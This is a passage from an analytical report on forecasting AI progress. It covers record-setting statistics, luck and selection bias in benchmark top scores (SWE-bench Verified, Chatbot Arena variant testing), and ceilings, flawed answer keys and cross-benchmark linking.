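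Yin and Wang report that no existing model reproduces all of this. The random walk from the earlier section on record theory comes close. Its record count grows as √n, the variance of that count grows as the square of its mean, and a recent record makes another one likely soon. But the tail of its waits, which has an exponent of 1.5, rules it out. The case for a new model therefore depends on an accurate estimate of γ, which is hard to obtain from short series.

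### Useful for the next few attempts, much less for the next thousand

A simple process shows how much the correlation could help a forecaster. Suppose the gap between consecutive records exceeds w attempts with probability 1/w. If q attempts have passed since the last record, the chance that none of the next k sets a record is q/(q + k).

Now take a task with 1,000 attempts so far. If the last record came 10 attempts ago, the chance of another within the next 10 is 50%. If it came 200 attempts ago, the chance is about 5%. An i.i.d. model would give 1% in both cases, because it uses only the total number of attempts.

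This advantage fades over a long period, because the forecaster has to predict the sum of many waits, and a single plateau can take up most of the period. If records were independent events with an expected total of 20, the standard deviation would be about 4.5. If the variance is close to the square of the mean, the standard deviation is about 20, and neither 3 records nor 45 would be surprising. A longer forecast period does not reduce the relative uncertainty, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean.

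Part of this pattern could come from pooling different tasks. Suppose that half the tasks have a 10% chance of a record at every attempt and the other half a 1% chance, with no clustering in either group. A short time since the last record is then evidence that the task is easy and that the next wait will be short. After 1,000 attempts, the easy tasks have about 100 records each and the hard ones about 10, so the mean across tasks is 55 and the standard deviation is 45. Both parts of the third pattern appear, although the time since the last record would not help anyone who already knew the task's rate. An AI forecaster usually cares about one series, and so needs to know whether the clustering exists within tasks or only between them.

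### Radical resets and incremental refinements

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with a model in which every solution consists of components. Each component has a score, and the solution's performance is a weighted sum of these scores. With some probability, an innovator makes a radical move, which gives every component a new random score. Otherwise the innovator makes an incremental move, which gives only one component a new random score.

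Near the frontier, a refinement is far more likely to succeed than a reset. Suppose a solution has ten equally weighted components, each scored between 0 and 1 and each currently at 0.9. A refinement redraws one component and succeeds if the new score is above 0.9, which happens one time in ten. A reset redraws all ten, and the chance that their sum exceeds 9 is one in 3.6 million.

If every move is a reset, the model reduces to i.i.d. draws. Once refinements have any positive probability, the record count grows as n/ln n to leading order, however common or rare they are. The chance that the next attempt sets a record then falls only as 1/ln n. The table compares this law with the two earlier ones, taking its unknown constant factor as 1:

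| Attempts | Records, i.i.d. draws | Records, random walk | n/ln n | Chance per attempt, 1/ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 22 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 35.7 | 145 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 112.8 | 1,086 | 11% |

The simple process above shows how the logarithm can arise. If gaps exceed w with probability 1/w, those short enough to fit into n attempts average about ln n, so n attempts contain about n/ln n records. But that process does not reproduce the large variance, because its count settles slowly towards n/ln n.

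The law also requires many components that can be improved. With exactly ten components, and with every refinement starting from the current best solution, each component would form its own i.i.d. record series. The total would rise from about 43 records after 1,000 attempts to only 66 after 10,000, while n/ln n rises more than sevenfold. The assumption of many components is reasonable for AI development in general, because a large AI system has a great many parts that engineers can adjust, but it is less reasonable for a benchmark on which only a few kinds of error remain.

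### Openness and the advantage of the record holder

The model implies that records come faster when everyone can see the best solution, because anyone can then refine it. Yin and Wang tested this with the Matlab contests, in which programmers compete on hard optimisation problems. The early contests were open throughout, while later ones hid all solutions for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases over the same interval.

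The comparison within a contest is stronger evidence than the comparison between old and new contests, which had different problems and participants. Records normally become rarer as attempts accumulate, but in these contests they became more frequent after disclosure. But more records need not mean more progress. When everyone can copy the leading entry, a participant can take the record with a tiny change, and that change counts as much as a breakthrough in a tally of records.

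The second prediction is about closed settings, where only the record holder can refine the best solution and everyone else has to beat it without seeing it. In the model, the holder's chance of a new record falls as 1/ln n, where n is the number of attempts, and everyone else's falls as 1/n. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the holder's chance halves and everyone else's falls a hundredfold. In the data science contests, holders kept a nearly constant rate while the rate for others fell roughly as 1/n. But holders are also the most skilled teams, and that alone would give them a higher rate.

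Yin and Wang suggest that the same forces act on AI companies. Open release of models would make records come faster, and companies that keep their best models secret would retain an advantage. This is an extrapolation, because their AI data cover published algorithms on small tasks, not the products of competing laboratories.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, allows a rough check of the predicted advantage from holding the record. The numbers are small, but they fit a difference between companies better than such an advantage. In Epoch AI's published list, 16 models set a new record between March 2024 and early June 2026. The company that held the record at the time released 22 models, and eight of them set records. Other companies released 127 models and set the other eight records. All eight of the holders' records were OpenAI's, and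 OpenAI did almost as well when another company was ahead. It set records with 8 of its 21 models while leading and with 4 of its 12 while behind.

### How long AI records last in days and in models

Anyone preparing for a dangerous capability needs to know when it will arrive. A forecast measured in attempts can give a date only when combined with a forecast of how quickly attempts will be made. Under the n/ln n law, an error in the predicted number of attempts causes an almost proportional error in the predicted number of records. After 1,000 attempts on a task, another 100 would bring about 14 records, and another 200 would bring about 28.

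The length of an AI record can be measured in time or in the number of models it outlasts. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the index for roughly a year, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Many of these changes were from one OpenAI model to another. GPT-4's record outlasted 54 other models. Each later record that has since fallen outlasted between 2 and 20, with a median of eight or nine.

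Apart from GPT-4's, these waits do not look heavy-tailed. When events occur at random at a constant rate, the standard deviation of the waits is about equal to their mean. The 16 completed leads after GPT-4's had a mean of 52 days and a standard deviation of 25, so they were more regular than random events would be. Including GPT-4's lead raises the mean to 70 days and the standard deviation to 77. Whether progress at the top of AI looks steady or punctuated therefore depends on whether that one long lead, near the start of the series, is counted.

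There is also no clear evidence of clustering. The correlation between one lead's length in days and the next one's is about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 16 leads. The i.i.d. model, however, clearly fails. It predicts about one further record from the 149 models released after Claude 3 Opus took the lead, and there were 16. The rate of new records showed no sign of falling over that period, but the series is too short to detect a decline as slow as 1/ln n.

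Both clocks give the same result here because listed models came out at a fairly steady pace, about five or six a month. But the list leaves out unreleased attempts, and some of the records are doubtful. For example, Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the Epoch AI list used for these counts, but trails it by 0.3 points in the data Epoch AI published with its analysis of GPT-4's lead.

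The calendar regularity probably reflects the way companies schedule their releases. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight leading companies improved their own best scores on 20 benchmarks, to set the pace of a simulated AI market. The typical interval was between 2.5 and 3.3 months, depending on the kind of ability tested. These intervals are between a company's own records, not records for the whole field. The method is also biased towards short waits, because it ignores the unfinished wait at the end of each series and cuts off three saturated benchmarks at their last frontier advance. OpenAI's median interval across benchmarks was 2.6 months but its mean was 4.4, so it improved much more slowly on some benchmarks than its release schedule suggests.

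### Electronic components in calendar time

M'Hamdi and Jeong's study of electronic components, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), comes closer to a real forecasting test because it uses calendar years and scores its predictions on later data. It draws on 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they took the 99th percentile of each year's products, or the first percentile where lower is better. The frontier is the best such value to date. An advance is a year in which the frontier improves by more than about 26%, and an episode is an unbroken run of such years.

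In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes of advance (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. Over the three years that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total improvement. M'Hamdi and Jeong describe progress as punctuated, but they caution that establishing such a mechanism would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events. A quick comparison with a simple rare-event model does not support a punctuated mechanism. In their larger sample, about 11% of yearly observations were advances. If advances occurred at that rate independently from year to year, about 89% of episodes would last one year, more than the 77.8% in the hand-picked set.

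M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether advances cluster within a capability, a question that pooled data leave open. The chance of an advance fell slightly as the time since the last one grew, in line with the correlation that Yin and Wang found. They then allowed for busier and quieter eras by shuffling the dates of advances only within eight-year blocks. With this adjustment, the effect was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.72), so slow changes in the overall pace could explain it even if one advance does not make the next more likely. This does not contradict Yin and Wang, because the data contain no count of attempts, but it weakens the case for using the time since the last record in a forecast by date.

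The forecasting test used an extended sample of 204 capabilities with 270 advances. A basic model used four facts about the frontier's history, including its recent change and the time since its last advance. A second model added 20 measures of the surrounding products, such as the gap between the best and the typical product, the number of competing manufacturers and the progress of the runner-up. Both models made predictions for each year from 2005 to 2023 using only data from earlier years.

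The extra data made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored them by the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen advance above a randomly chosen non-advance, where guessing gives 0.5. The larger model scored 0.042 lower on average (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074) and did worse in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident, since advances followed only 10.7% of the time when it gave them a 20% to 30% chance.

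In electronics, information about the products behind the leader did not help predict when the frontier would move. This matters for AI because one of the main arguments for probability models of the frontier is that they can use the near misses that a trend line ignores. The test was hard for a model with 24 inputs, since the earliest fits had as few as 55 observations and the whole sample contained only 270 advances. A model with two or three well-chosen additions might have done better. But AI forecasters have even fewer frontier advances to learn from, so they face the same risk of fitting noise.

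## How much of a top score is luck or the number of entrants

The studies of record sizes and waiting times treat each measured score as the system's true ability, but a benchmark is only a sample of tasks. A model that would solve 75% of all tasks of a certain kind may solve 73% or 77% of the ones on the test. These errors average out to zero for a model chosen in advance, but the top model's score tends to be too high, because a model is more likely to come first if its error was positive. Petroleum engineers first described this effect, called the winner's curse, in 1971, in auctions for oil leases.

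### Ten equally able models on one test

Suppose that ten models each have a true success rate of 75% and take the same 500-task test. The standard error of one score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 1.94 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the best of ten scores lies 1.54 standard errors above the average, so the top model should score about 78%. A buyer who takes that score as the model's ability overestimates it by three points, even though each score is unbiased.

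Real models tend to solve and fail the same tasks, which makes the excess smaller. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. Neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically differed on only 61 tasks, while two independent models, each with a 75% success rate, would differ on about 188. With this much overlap, the expected excess falls from 3.0 points to about 1.7.

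The excess also shrinks as the gap between the models' true success rates grows. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two independent models with true rates of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. On average, the winner scored 51.5% but had a true rate of only 50.3%, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the gap was ten points, the excess almost disappeared.

### Estimating the excess on real leaderboards

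True abilities are unknown on a real leaderboard, so Xu and colleagues estimate the excess by resampling the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the procedure is:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats.
2. Score and rank every model on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the model that comes first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
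5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller test is noisier than the full one.

The result is the amount to subtract from the top score. The same steps give an adjustment for second place, third place and so on. Each draw of a task includes every model's result on that task, which preserves the overlap in what the models solve.

Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters because the observed gaps between close models are partly luck, and full-size resampling understates that luck. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where the models' true abilities were known, the top score was 1.41 points too high on average. Correcting it with full-size resamples left 0.46 points of that error, while smaller resamples left 0.21.

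The method assumes that the set of models is fixed and that the tasks are i.i.d. draws from a larger population. The proof that it works also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Xu and colleagues present this as an idealisation, so the tests on real data are stronger evidence for the method than the proof is.

For those tests, they split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, using one half to pick the winner and the other to measure how good it was. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average size of the error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But it left more than three points of excess on one 50-task benchmark and subtracted too much on another. The correction also removes only the average bias. In the simulation, the typical error of a corrected top score was still 1.55 points, down from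 1.97.

The adjustments for the full benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. These are six of the 14:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Adjustment (points) | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
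| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

The leading group contains the models whose plausible ranks overlap with the leader's. Top scores on small tests need the largest adjustments, and halving the excess due to luck takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the excess to half a point.

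These figures cover only the luck of which tasks are on the test. They leave out the variation between repeated runs of the same model, test questions that leaked into training data, and selective reporting. The size of the resamples matters too. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the estimate is 1.12 points with the standard setting and 1.91 with much smaller resamples. (The 0.90 in the table is an average over two entries tied for the lead.)

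### Thirteen records in one year

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment.

A new leader may be better than the old one even if the top score rose only slightly, because the previous record was also a lucky top score and some of the luck cancels in the difference. The adjustment also applies to the leaderboard of February 2026, not to the dates when individual records were set. However, a direct comparison of two entries gives even less support to records set by small margins. If two equally able models have different results on 61 tasks, the newer one will beat the older by four tasks (0.8 points) or more about 30% of the time. A convincing lead would be roughly 16 tasks, or just over three points.

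The number of records is much stronger evidence of progress than any single record. If the quality of entries had not changed, record theory predicts that 173 entries would produce 5.7 records on average over the leaderboard's whole history, with about a one in 500 chance of 13 or more. Even if nine-tenths of the entries had arrived in 2025, the expected number of records that year would have been 2.3. Luck in measurement can't explain a higher count, because lucky scores from an unchanging population are still i.i.d. draws, so the expected number of records stays the same.

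The sizes of the rises support the same conclusion. Scores on a 500-task test move in steps of 0.2 points, so 13 rises with this median, six of them above the adjustment, add up to at least eight points, far more than the estimated luck in the final score. Scores clearly rose over the year, even though most of the individual records are doubtful.

It is less clear that the models themselves improved. Each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and controls its steps. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds ran it. In Xu and colleagues' data, three of the top seven entries used Claude 4.5 Opus. A record can therefore come from better scaffolds, or from more teams trying scaffolds on one good model. The expected number of records among 173 entries would not rise just because entries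 arrived faster, but it could rise if the number of unpublished trials behind each entry grew over time.

### Neighbours at the top cannot be ordered

Two other studies of SWE-bench Verified reached similar conclusions about its ranking. Both used 134 entries with published results for each task. Liu and colleagues compared neighboring entries in the top thirty, counting only the tasks on which the two had different results. None of the 29 pairs showed a statistically significant difference. There were 285 tasks that all of the top ten entries solved and 51 that all ten failed, so only the other 164 tasks could separate them.

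The same test did find differences where abilities were further apart. On a larger version of SWE-bench with 2,294 tasks, where scores ran from 0.2% to 52.6%, the test distinguished 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Even within the top thirty on Verified, 41 of the 435 pairs remained distinguishable after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The ranking therefore gives some information about distant entries but almost none about neighbours. Distinguishing a typical pair of neighbours in the top ten would require around 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

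Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, used a different standard that gave equal weight to each of the 12 code repositories behind the tasks and required a lead of at least two points. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, five had a clear winner, 39 did not, and the result for one depended on the weighting. After correcting for making 45 comparisons at once, Huang found no clear winner in any pair.

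Failing to find a difference between two entries doesn't show that they are equal. The size of the leading group also depends on the assumptions. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, it shrinks from 13 entries to four if we assume that tasks from the same repository tend to become easier or harder together.

### Private variants and the number of hidden entrants

Companies can also test many versions of a model and publish only one. Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena, and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them. TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* (2025) notes that this method is not foolproof, but a Google DeepMind engineer who had criticised part of the study did not dispute the count of ten. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose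 models compete on the same leaderboard.

How much such testing raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two simulated estimates of the gain, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores spread. That is correct, because the best variant's expected excess over the average is proportional to the spread.

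In an experiment with real votes, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model on LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Both sides are right, because two identical models with standard errors of about 11 points should differ by around 12 points on average, and a company that could keep the higher score would gain from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

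LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new users vote. The estimate is plausible. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high. A fixed test such as SWE-bench has no new tasks to correct a lucky score, so the score stays on the leaderboard.

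Any gain that survives the new votes reflects a real difference between variants. The Decoder reports that LMArena welcomes testing that helps companies build models people prefer. This defence is fair as long as the tested version is the one people can use. In April 2025, however, Meta's high score came from a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and never released, and the ordinary version did much worse. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

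LMArena also says that any company may test variants if LMArena has capacity, and that it publishes only the released model's score. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this does not answer the main criticism, because companies can still choose their best scorer while the other scores stay hidden. LMArena has since promised that if a company tested more than ten variants at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. That would deal with the luck in the published score, but analysts would still not know how many variants the company had tested.

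### Effects on forecasts

Noise in record scores distorts forecasts most when they are based on entries only a few months apart. Suppose the frontier on SWE-bench Verified rises by eight points a year, and a forecaster estimates that pace from two entries. Given the overlap that Liu and colleagues found, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the entries are six months apart, the estimated pace has a standard error of about three points a year, which is large compared with the true pace of eight. If they are three years apart, the standard error is about half a point a year.

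A constant excess doesn't affect the slope, because it raises the first and last records equally. A growing excess biases the slope, but only slightly. With the same overlap, going from 10 to 100 equally able entrants over three years would raise the expected top score by about 1.1 points, or less than 0.4 points a year.

The timing of the next record is much more sensitive to luck. If a record is 1.7 points too high and the frontier rises eight points a year, it takes about two and a half months before a model with average luck can match it. At two points a year, it takes ten months. During that time the leaderboard shows a plateau although systems are still improving, and a trend line fitted only to records leaves out the better models. A high quantile depends less on a single lucky entry. Forecasters who use the maximum can reduce the problem by retesting each new record holder on fresh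 tasks, because the model was not selected for its score on those tasks.

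## What happens when a benchmark reaches its ceiling or is replaced

Retesting a record holder removes luck from its score, but it can't reveal further progress once the test has no harder tasks left. When the best score on a benchmark stops rising, it may be close to 100%, or errors in the answer key may keep even a perfect system below 100%. Systems may also have stopped getting better at the tasks. The flat curve looks the same in all three cases, but a better test would reveal further progress only in the first two.

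### Telling the ceilings apart

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models are indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but further from the ceiling, they call it stagnated, since a new kind of model might still pull ahead. In practice their index cannot separate the two, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. For 29 of 60 benchmarks the index was at least 0.7, which they class as high.

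That count is generous because it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep very large tests from dominating. On a 500-question test with scores around 75%, the top five models can be almost 8 points apart and still count as highly saturated. With the true number of questions, the limit would be 1.6 points. Switching to the true number hardly changes the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them keep their original category out of the five.

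Errors in answer keys are common even on easy tests. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were flawed, and the best models were scoring about 95%. One problem describes ten cattle stalls and then refers to "the twenty stalls". On most of the benchmarks, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures.

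On most of the cleaned tests, no model answered everything correctly, and the remaining failures were real. When a question asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Researchers had been dismissing the last few points below a perfect score as noise, but some of those lost points reflected this weakness.

Hard tests can be worse, because few people can check the answers. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, where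 many frequently failed tasks had checks that rejected working solutions. This may explain some of the 51 tasks that all ten top entries failed.

### Why an extreme value fit finds the test's maximum

Scores near 100% always appear to have an endpoint, and an analyst might mistake it for a limit of ability. The model introduced earlier, score = σ(α(C − D)), shows why this would be wrong. Suppose that capability C has an exponential tail with mean m, and so no upper limit. Near the top, the share of questions that a system gets wrong is about e^(−α(C − D)). This share is below ε only if C exceeds D + ln(1/ε)/α, and the probability of that is proportional to

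ε^(1/(αm)).

Scores with this property follow a generalised Pareto distribution with ξ = −αm and an endpoint at 100%. For example, if αm is 0.5, a fit to scores above 90% gives ξ = −0.5 and σ_u = 5 points, so the endpoint is 90 + 5/0.5 = 100. If the same systems take a test with twice the slope, ξ is −1 and σ_u is 10 points, so the endpoint is 90 + 10/1 = 100. Changing the test changed the shape parameter, but the endpoint stayed at 100% even though capability had no limit.

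A fitted endpoint below 100% is no easier to interpret. The highest possible score would be 98.2% if capability stopped where α(C − D) equals 4, and 98% if capability had no limit but 2% of the official answers were wrong. An analyst could tell these cases apart only by inspecting the questions.

### Logits and a faulty answer key

The logit is the usual remedy for a ceiling. It turns 90%, 99% and 99.9% into 2.20, 4.60 and 6.91, so each tenfold cut in errors adds about 2.3. This works only if the answer key is correct. Suppose that 2% of the official answers are wrong and that systems never match them by accident. The measured score is then 0.98 times the true one:

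| True accuracy | True logit | Measured score | Measured logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 88.2% | 2.01 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 97.0% | 3.48 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 97.9% | 3.84 |
| 100% | infinite | 98.0% | 3.89 |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of 2.31 logits, but the measured scores rise by only 0.36 logits. A trend line in logits would flatten sharply, and a forecaster would report a slowdown while systems were eliminating nearly all their remaining errors.

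An analyst who knows the answer key's error rate can correct a measured score by dividing it by the fraction of the key that is right, but the result is very sensitive to the error rate. A measured score of 97% corresponds to a true logit of 4.2 if 1.5% of the key is wrong, 4.6 if 2% is wrong, and 5.3 if 2.5% is wrong.

Changing the scoring rule can also spread out the top scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of simple questions in families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but only 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed on a whole family. If errors were independent, 96% and 98% would become 85% and 92% when raised to the fourth power, so most of the wider spread comes from the scoring formula. The rule makes unreliability easier to see, but it magnifies noise in the scores as well as differences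 between them.

### Curves fitted to the running maximum

If a ceiling is visible in the history of a benchmark, a forecaster could try to estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the running maximum. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for five benchmarks, using scores from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. He compared a straight line with two S-curves. The logistic curve is symmetrical, while the Gompertz curve approaches its ceiling more gradually than it leaves its floor. He chose between them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models:

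| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Best fit | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Line | none |
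| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Line | none |

Most of these comparisons don't clearly favor one curve. On MMLU the three curves are within 1.1 points of each other, so even the worst has more than half the support of the best. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is impossible. Only two results look clear, that the line has the most support on MATH and that it is rejected on GPQA Diamond.

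Even the result on GPQA Diamond depends on the form of AIC. Each S-curve has four parameters fitted to only seven to ten data points. The standard correction for small samples raises the AIC of the S-curves by 24 more than that of the line when there are eight data points, and by 52 more when there are seven. With that correction, the straight line would have the lowest AIC on all five benchmarks, although it must eventually pass 100%. The running maximum has too few data points to locate its ceiling.

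A shrinking spread between models' scores is an earlier sign of trouble. Krakauer defines a benchmark as saturated when the standard deviation of scores among models of about the same date approaches zero. He did not measure the decline, but the logistic curve implies how fast it should be. Two models one logit apart differ by 24 points when their scores are centred on 50%, by 9 points at 90%, and by only 1 point at 99%. On a 500-question test, the standard error of that last gap is about 0.6 points if the models' errors are independent, so two models that were once easy to rank have become hard to tell apart. If an extreme value model were fitted to the raw scores, its scale parameter would fall, just as it would if developers had really become more alike.

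### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on a hard test can rise quickly towards its ceiling, as they have on Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the test because models kept saturating existing benchmarks. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 experts, according to Epoch AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in January 2025, when the best model scored 8%. By 1 April the best score on the questions without images was 18.6%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

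These three scores come from different conditions because the second leaves out the image questions and the last model used tools. If we treat them as one series anyway, the best score rose by about three points a month. Assuming 100% is possible, a straight line through the first and last scores reaches it in about nine months, while a line in logits reaches 95% after a year.

The highest achievable score on Humanity's Last Exam is probably well below 100%, because some of its questions or answers are wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions using experts and AI models. It confirmed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain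 came from those questions, they make up about a quarter of the test. A system that always gave the correct answer might then score not much above 75% on the original, so the frontier may already be close to the practical ceiling.

This estimate may be inaccurate for three reasons. Clearer wording may have made some questions easier as well as more accurate. Because AI models helped check the answers, the corrections may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. Systems can also match the official answer to a flawed question.

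Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) among its legacy tests, together with GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and uses a refined version called HLE-Diamond in its current index. HLE became a legacy test less than two years after its launch, and anyone forecasting from its past scores now has to link them to scores on another benchmark.

### Putting different tests on one scale

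Models that took more than one test provide a link between those tests. Suppose that two tests both have a slope α of 2 and that the old one has a difficulty D of 1. Model A scores 80% on the old test, which has a logit of 1.39, so its capability is 1 + 1.39/2 = 1.69. It scores 20% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 1.69 + 0.69 = 2.39. Model B takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its capability is also 2.39. Both models are now on one scale, and B's expected score on the old test is 94%.

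Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once:

1. They collected 1,324 scores, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. This filled about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.
2. They gave each model an unknown capability C and each benchmark an unknown difficulty D and slope α.
3. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Without this step, adding the same amount to every C and D would fit the data equally well.
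4. They chose the remaining 253 values to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.
5. They fitted a line through the capabilities of the models that were the best at their release.

The slope of that line is the estimate used in earlier sections, 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that average pace, GPT-5 (2.65) is about two years of progress ahead of GPT-4 (1.60). The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method, with rescaled units, to data that Epoch AI keeps updating.

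The model doesn't use dates, so it doesn't force progress to look steady, which counts in favour of the straight line. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model to 100 random selections of benchmarks, 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period mattered more, because including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46).

The size of a unit still depends on the assumed S-curve. A version with straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well, so the data do not establish that moving from 1.6 to 2.1 is as much progress as moving from 2.1 to 2.6.

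The scale also describes each model with one number, which is a fair approximation. On Krakauer's five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models, and 77% after he removed the common trend over time. But some models depart from it systematically. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding another programming test could therefore raise Claude models on the index even if the models hadn't changed.

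Linking also does not fully solve the ceiling problem. The fit uses raw scores, and once a model's capability is well above a test's difficulty, a large further gain changes its predicted score by only a point or two. Old tests therefore provide little information about the newest models, so estimates of those models' capability depend mostly on the newest tests. The difficulties of these tests are the least well measured, because few models have done well on them. Ho and colleagues think these difficulties are somewhat overestimated. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, an overestimate of 0.3 units would make a forecast of when models reach 50% on such a test about six months too late.

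### Do joined series stay comparable?

Costa audited the public record behind AI forecasts up to August 2026, using 62 systems that he selected. One of his checks compared the METR time horizons of the seven systems with results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's tasks. If the new version had only multiplied every result by the same factor, plotting the two sets of results against each other on logarithmic axes would give a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

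A doubling on the old version thus corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. To an analyst who switched from version 1.0 to version 1.1, progress would appear to speed up by 21% even if the actual rate had stayed the same, and a doubling time of seven months would appear to fall to 5.8 months.

The estimate rests on only seven systems, and the interval barely excludes 1. Dropping any one system left the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single result is responsible. The regression also ignores noise in the old measurements, but such noise usually lowers a slope, so it probably didn't raise this one above 1. The size of the effect is much less certain. A true departure of this size would reach statistical significance only 63% of the time, and estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, for the same reason that top scores do.

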